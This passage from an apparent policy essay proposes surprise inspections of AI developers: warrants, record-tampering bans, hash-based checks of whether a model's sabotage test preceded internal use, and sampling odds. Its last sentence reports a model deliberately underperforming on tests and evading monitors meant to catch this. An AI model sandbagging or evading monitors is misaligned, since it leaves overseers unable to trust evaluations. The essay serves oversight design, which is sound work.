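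- a clear list of who may enter, and which premises, systems and records they may examine
- a neutral way to choose when and whom to inspect, such as a random draw
- a procedure for getting a warrant without alerting the company
- a quick hearing for a company that objects to handing over records, and a ban on altering the records in the meantime
- penalties for refusing a valid warrant or warning staff about an inspection.

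Federal workplace-safety law already punishes people who give unauthorised notice of an inspection. The ban on altering records would matter most for an AI developer, because a hearing could delay an inspection by a week, and without the ban the developer could use that time to alter its logs.

A permanent inspector doesn't fit the warrant system as neatly, because a warrant normally authorises a particular search. Congress could require companies to accept resident inspectors as a condition of a licence to train frontier models. In *Barlow's* the Court reasoned that a business entering a regulated trade in effect consents to its restrictions. That reasoning would help the government, but a company might still challenge such an intrusive condition. Private evaluators might raise the same issue, because a court could decide that they were acting for the government if a law forced companies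 to admit them.

Requiring companies to send in hashes and routine records would raise fewer of these problems, since nobody has to enter the building.

### A worked check: did the safety test come first?

Suppose a company's framework requires it to test whether a new model would sabotage ordinary employees' code before those employees can use the model. The test must use the same version of the model that employees will get, and the head of safety must approve the result. An inspector arrives unannounced to check whether the company has met these requirements.

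The inspector first copies the past quarter's records without saying which model they are for. The request covers

- the framework, with the dates of any changes
- the log of which models answered employees' requests, and when
- the records of jobs run on the company's chips
- the test reports and the raw results behind them
- the approvals.

Next, the inspector checks that the company's list of internal models is complete. Any model that answered employees' requests but isn't on the list is itself a finding. The chip records may reveal other unlisted models, although METR has noted that companies differ in how thoroughly they track their internal computing.

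Only then does the inspector pick a model at random and put its records in order:

| Time | Event | Version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 18:00 | Sabotage test ends with a pass | 41 |
| 4 March, 10:00 | Head of safety approves the model | 41 |
| 4 March, 14:00 | First ordinary employee uses the model | 43 |

The hashes of the two versions' weights don't match, because engineers kept training the model overnight, so employees received a version that nobody had tested. Anyone who read only the test report would conclude that the company had complied, because the dates are in the right order. Giving employees the untested version is a finding even if version 43 turns out to be harmless.

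The result would be different if the framework allowed small updates without a new test. The inspector would then look for a decision, made before 14:00 on 4 March, that the overnight training counted as small. An explanation written after the inspector arrived wouldn't be enough.

Other results need different treatment:

| What the inspector discovers | How to record it |
|---|---|
| The company ran the test after employees had started using the model | A breach, even if the model passed |
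| The report exists but the raw results are missing | A record-keeping fault, which doesn't prove that the company skipped the test |
| Someone changed the date on a report | A serious breach, whatever the result of the test |
| The company followed the rule, but the test was too easy | No breach, but a warning to whoever sets the standard |

With a week's notice, the company could have tested version 43 and added a new report to the file. To hide the fault, staff would also have had to backdate the report and change the chip records to match. If the inspector already held nightly hashes of those records, the change would be obvious. Without the hashes, the check depends much more on surprise.

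Checking a single model may not reveal much. Suppose the company put 20 versions into internal use during the quarter and broke the rule for two of them. An inspector who checks one at random has a 10 per cent chance of picking a bad one. With five, the chance of including at least one is

1 - (15 × 14) / (20 × 19) ≈ 45 per cent.

A program could compare the dates and hashes for all 20 and find both. The inspector could then use the time saved to rerun some of the tests, because a pass isn't always reliable. According to GovAI, OpenAI found that its Astra model could deliberately do badly on tests when prompted to, and could evade even monitors designed to catch this.
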